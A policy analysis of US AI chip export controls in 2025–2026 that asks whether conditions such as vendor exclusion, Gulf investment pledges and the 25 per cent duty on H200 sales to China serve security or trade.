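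Supply is the more important limit. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Production has probably grown since, but the November 2026 rule also cuts Chinese companies off from much of the computing they rented in South-East Asia. They will need more Ascend chips at home, which will leave Huawei with fewer to export in the short term.

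The danger is greater over several years. If a Malaysian or Saudi operator built a hall around Ascend chips, BIS would have no licence to attach conditions to and no right to visit, and the hall would contain the equipment that the supply-chain conditions are meant to exclude. Operators are less likely to make that choice if the conditions are quick to satisfy, and they would accept a supplier ban limited to switches and similar devices much more easily than one that covered every part in the hall.

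## Whether the conditions serve security or trade

An operator choosing between American and Chinese chips has to guess how the American terms will change. If the conditions exist to stop diversion and tampering, an operator with good evidence of compliance should keep its supply. If the US government uses them mainly to sell American products or win concessions, the state of trade talks may matter more than that evidence. A government that wants only a concession also has little reason to pay for careful inspections after getting it.

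### The security case

BIS called its January 2025 worldwide controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Much of the concern is military. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. AI models can now find exploitable software flaws, so accelerators that a reseller diverts to a Chinese military laboratory could directly reduce that lead.

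The other concern is theft of model weights. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies its weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. When an American company runs its model in Abu Dhabi, the datacenter there holds a copy of the weights, so the site's locks, staff vetting and management controllers protect an American asset.

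Supporters of vendor exclusion add that inspection cannot settle whether a vendor is safe. After a decade of checks on Huawei, British engineers could still offer only limited assurance, and no inspection can rule out an order that the Chinese government might give the company later.

BIS's record weakens the argument about weights. The November 2026 rule removed the export control on them, and a draft rule Commerce circulated in February 2026 did not cover them, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. The detailed datacenter security terms of January 2025 never took effect. Individual licences and AI companies' contracts now provide most of the protection for weights stored abroad.

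### The trade case

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, told CNBC why the United States would again let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software that work together.

Eight days later President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. The Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) states the aim of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI and securing "our continued technological dominance". Groups of companies propose packages that must include chips and servers, storage, cloud services, networking, AI models, security measures and applications. They name their target countries and state how much of the hardware comes from American factories.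 The government can support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

A foreign operator that buys such a package gets switches and storage along with its accelerators, so it has little reason to buy from Huawei. A ban on Chinese vendors therefore creates demand for the products that the programme finances. This suggests a trade motive, but BIS wrote its vendor terms in October 2024 and January 2025, under a different president and months before the order.

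The US-EU joint trade statement of 21 August 2025 ties purchases to security more directly. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, or about 1.3 million chips at $30,000 each. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern", and the United States would try to ease chip exports once those requirements were in place. The security requirements could prevent diversion, but the purchasing target has no security function. The statement is not legally binding, and it does not define the requirements, so European datacenter operators cannot prepare for them.

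Officials can justify a trade measure on security grounds, or the reverse, so how a condition operates is better evidence of its purpose than the reasons stated in its preamble. Useful evidence includes whether the condition also binds American and allied companies, whether exceptions are for sale, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether the terms are public.

### Do American and allied companies face the same terms?

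A government concerned about flaws would restrict flawed equipment regardless of who made it. The January 2025 clause excluded suppliers based on where they were headquartered and whether they appeared on a US list. It did not bar servers with unpatched AMI firmware or old Cisco routers, although attackers have exploited flaws in both.

The clause was as generous to American companies' foreign competitors as to American companies, even though it looks protectionist. An operator could buy switches from Finland, cameras from Sweden or power supplies from Taiwan. BIS could have drawn the line much more tightly if it had wanted only to help American manufacturers. The clause is consistent with a concern about manufacturers that China can give orders to. It protects the United States better than it protects the operator, though, because an Emirati company may also worry about manufacturers that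 Washington can give orders to.

The warning against Huawei's Ascend chips looks more commercial. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this with a milder statement about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The legal basis is General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has broken export rules in connection with it. Being aware of a high probability of a violation counts as knowing.

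According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, BIS had mostly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own violations. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia, which warned the whole industry that servicing them was risky. The Ascend guidance gives the same kind of warning about a line of chips. BIS therefore gave up an absolute claim that it would have had to defend, but kept most of the deterrent.

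BIS had some reason for suspicion, because in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found a chip from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. But Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, writes that BIS aims to deter companies from using Chinese chips in place of American designs. The guidance does not allege that the chips contain backdoors, and it would not protect anyone's data from tampering. It could still serve security more broadly by reducing the income Huawei spends on better chips.

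BIS's November 2026 rule does not exempt American cloud companies from the licence requirement for datacenters with large Chinese customers. But it does exempt companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if their suppliers report. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

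This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals that may be waiting months for a licence. It also has a security rationale, because prosecutors can reach an American company's executives and assets. The Super Micro case shows the limits of that rationale, since the accused include a co-founder of a Californian company who was allegedly willing to risk prosecution.

### Can money buy an exception?

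A payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army or a datacenter harder to rob, so if paying affects whether a licence is granted, something other than security is influencing the decision.

According to the White House, the UAE promised in May 2025 to build or finance datacenters in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it would get at home. 3DTested's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, an article on a minor technology site, reports that the Gulf licences required a matching dollar for every dollar of AI investment at home. In October, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments, the US government approved chips for the country, but only for American companies such as Oracle.

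G42 was still waiting for the outcome of its chip talks with the US, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The company had reportedly built its datacenters with hardware only from Western countries, separated the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems, and barred Chinese nationals from working there. Its measures already met industry standards, so it had few improvements left to offer.

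Commerce approved G42's chips six weeks later, together with Humain's, in the same week that Saudi Arabia's crown prince visited Washington and raised the kingdom's promised investment to almost $1 trillion. The timing suggests diplomacy mattered more than any late improvement in security, but does not prove it. Risk analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested the administration was short of "bandwidth", and officials may also have wanted more time to consider an operator with a history of Chinese partnerships.

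The draft rule of early 2026 would have turned the Gulf approach into a system. BIS would have required permission for almost every export of AI accelerators, giving Washington "broad control over whether other countries can build facilities" for AI, in the words of Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The terms grew stricter with size:

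| Size of installation | Terms in the draft, as Reuters described them |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption, if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits from US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI datacenters, or security guarantees |

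Monitoring, assurances and visits all make sense as safeguards against diversion, and it is reasonable to ask more of larger sites. The last row is harder to explain. Alper and Nellis write that officials were considering investments "or" security guarantees, which would let a rich country pay instead of giving a guarantee. RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026) describes host countries making security promises and pledging "matching" investments. In that version, the investment would be an extra price and would not replace any protection.

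At $30,000 a chip, 200,000 chips cost $6 billion, so a matching pledge would be at least another $6 billion. 3DTested's article says this would in effect double buyers' costs, which is an exaggeration because the buyer would own a datacenter that earns rent. But the buyer would have to raise the money and could not invest it elsewhere.

Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official, told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure, but he worried that its worldwide scope showed an intention to use the controls as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Scope alone is weak evidence of that intention, because smugglers have since begun moving to Europe and a licence requirement covering allies could prevent diversion. The investment demand is much better evidence that the controls are meant as leverage.

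Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it for review. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Commerce had already said publicly that it was discussing how to formalise the Gulf approach, so the idea may return.

### The H200 sales to China

The clearest example of payment for access is on chips sold to China itself. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales there in return for licences. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government.

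American law makes such a payment awkward, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The government therefore collects the money as an import duty under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. The duty covers a narrow set of semiconductors not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* reports that the duty is a condition for allowing the sales, and that customs collects it as the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

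The security rule published the next day gives Nvidia a reason to send the chips through the United States. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the chips there. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications to ship straight from Taiwan. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) does not mention the payment. The laboratory test is a sensible check on the product, but doing it in the United States also lets customs tax the chips.

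Exporters that pay must still meet the security certification requirements. But the payment came with the end of a near-ban on a chip whose usefulness to China's military had not changed. Announcing the change, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). There is a security argument for the sales, since money that Chinese companies spend on Nvidia's chips does not fund Huawei's research.

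The quantities make that argument hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Each approved Chinese company may reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that allowance is:

100,000 × 15,832 ≈ 1.58 billion TPP

1.58 billion ÷ 12 million ≈ 132

One company's allowance is 132 times the computing power that a datacenter in Johor may rent to the same company without a licence. American officials can visit Johor much more easily than Shenzhen.

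### Is anyone checking?

A condition that nobody checks does little for security, although it may still be useful in a negotiation. The H200 rule has nine certifications, and their strength varies with their purpose:

| Purpose | What the exporter must show | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American buyers and the US lead in computing (3) | Chips already sold in the United States; no delay to American orders; sales to China no more than half the American total, measured in TPP | BIS, from American sales records |
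| Keeping out forbidden users (4) | No military use; screening of customers; a list of remote users from China, Russia and other listed places; limits on what cloud customers do with the chips and the models they train | Mostly the Chinese buyer |
| Securing the site (1) | A description of the buyer's physical security | Mostly the Chinese buyer |
| Confirming the product (1) | A laboratory test of each shipment, usually by sample | A US laboratory with no stake in the sale |

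The best evidence covers how powerful the chips are and whether American customers got theirs first. Evidence about who uses the chips in China comes mainly from the buyer. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but site visits in China need the Chinese government's cooperation, and BIS has too few inspectors even for countries that welcome them.

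The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff in recent months to speed up the approvals. An agency concerned mainly with misuse would have little reason to hurry a sale to the country it is trying to restrict, though fast approval is not necessarily careless.

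The government does a better job of checking in cases of diversion to China. BIS asked for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed and blacklisted Megaspeed, and prosecutors have charged people over Super Micro's servers. These actions cost American companies sales, which is good evidence that at least part of the government takes diversion seriously.

### Are the terms published?

If officials publish the terms, operators know what to do and outsiders can see whether similar buyers are treated alike. Keeping the terms secret makes it easier to adjust the price for each buyer.

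BIS published the H200 rule and the November 2026 rule in full. It also published the AI Diffusion Rule but then set it aside with a press release, and Pillsbury writes that this left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the head of the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, a law requiring agencies to submit their rules to Congress would have applied to it.

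BIS has published its Ascend guidance, but not how broadly it interprets it in practice. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups that supplying a part for a server with a restricted Chinese chip, or updating software that supports the chip, could count as a violation. He finds the legal basis unclear and suggests that BIS put its interpretation in an official document. A Malaysian operator with a few Ascend servers could lose software support for them even though no published rule prohibits that support.

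The Gulf licences and the investment promises behind them remain mostly unpublished. Secrecy about a site's defences has a security purpose, but disclosing the size of an investment pledge would not help an attacker. Judged by what remains secret, the Gulf deals look more like trade agreements than security arrangements.

### China's conditions on American chips

China has also imposed conditions in the name of security. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 had any. The American proposal to verify chips' locations thus gave China a reason to distrust the chips.

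In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told state-funded datacenters to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Semafor cites a Financial Times report that customs officers had increased port inspections to keep out Nvidia's chips.

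China then turned out not to want all the chips the United States was willing to sell. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The following month, China let in the first chips under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. BIS's case-by-case review covers only users in Macau and in China, which for export control includes Hong Kong. If both sets of terms hold, most of the chips could go only to Hong Kong and Macau.

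By 17 November, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the approved chips and stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs charged the duty on the full price, it raised about $600 million.

On the same four questions, China's conditions look mostly commercial. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded datacenters covers every foreign maker, whatever its record, and exempts every Chinese one. The authorities have published neither the guidance nor any test results. State funding is also an odd criterion for a security measure, because a state-funded weather centre would have to avoid Nvidia's chips while a private company with millions of people's messages could apply to import them. The rule guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But China has no equivalent of the 25 per cent payment, and its fear of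 a remote shut-off has some basis, since American lawmakers are discussing chips that need a licence to operate.

### The security exception in trade law

World trade rules generally forbid export restrictions and require a country to treat its trading partners equally. Licences that depend on the destination would normally break both rules. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear material, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or a war "or other emergency in international relations".

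The United States argues that each country decides for itself whether the security exception applies. World Trade Organization panels disagree. In 2019 a panel reviewing Russian transit restrictions held that it could examine whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs imposed under Section 232, the law also used for the duty on H200s.

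On that reasoning, customer checks and stock counts could qualify as measures to prevent the supply of a foreign military. A demand that an ally finance a datacenter in Texas would be much harder to defend. China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it. A ruling would have little practical effect, because the losing side could appeal to a body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

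### Both motives at once

Many officials would say the conditions serve both security and trade. BIS has leverage only over datacenters that want American chips, so in their view selling chips widely also serves security. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it listed both aims, promoting "the global adoption of American technology" and preventing its use against US national security.

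BIS also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury leads much of the trade negotiation with China, so its role could be a sign of commercial motives. But the rule takes business away from Nvidia and American cloud companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, a trade penalty the government is using to enforce a security rule.

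Judging the conditions one by one is more useful than treating market share as security, which would make almost any sale a security measure, including the sale of 100,000 accelerators to a Chinese company. Stock counts, customer checks and site visits would make sense even if no American company gained from them, but the 25 per cent duty and the matching investments would not. Excluding Chinese switches has both a security purpose and a commercial benefit, and the operator can't tell from the text which one led an official to include it.

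Washington could make this easier by putting security conditions in the export licence and investment promises in a separate, published trade agreement. An operator would then not risk losing its chips over a late investment payment, and could not use a large payment to excuse a failed inspection.
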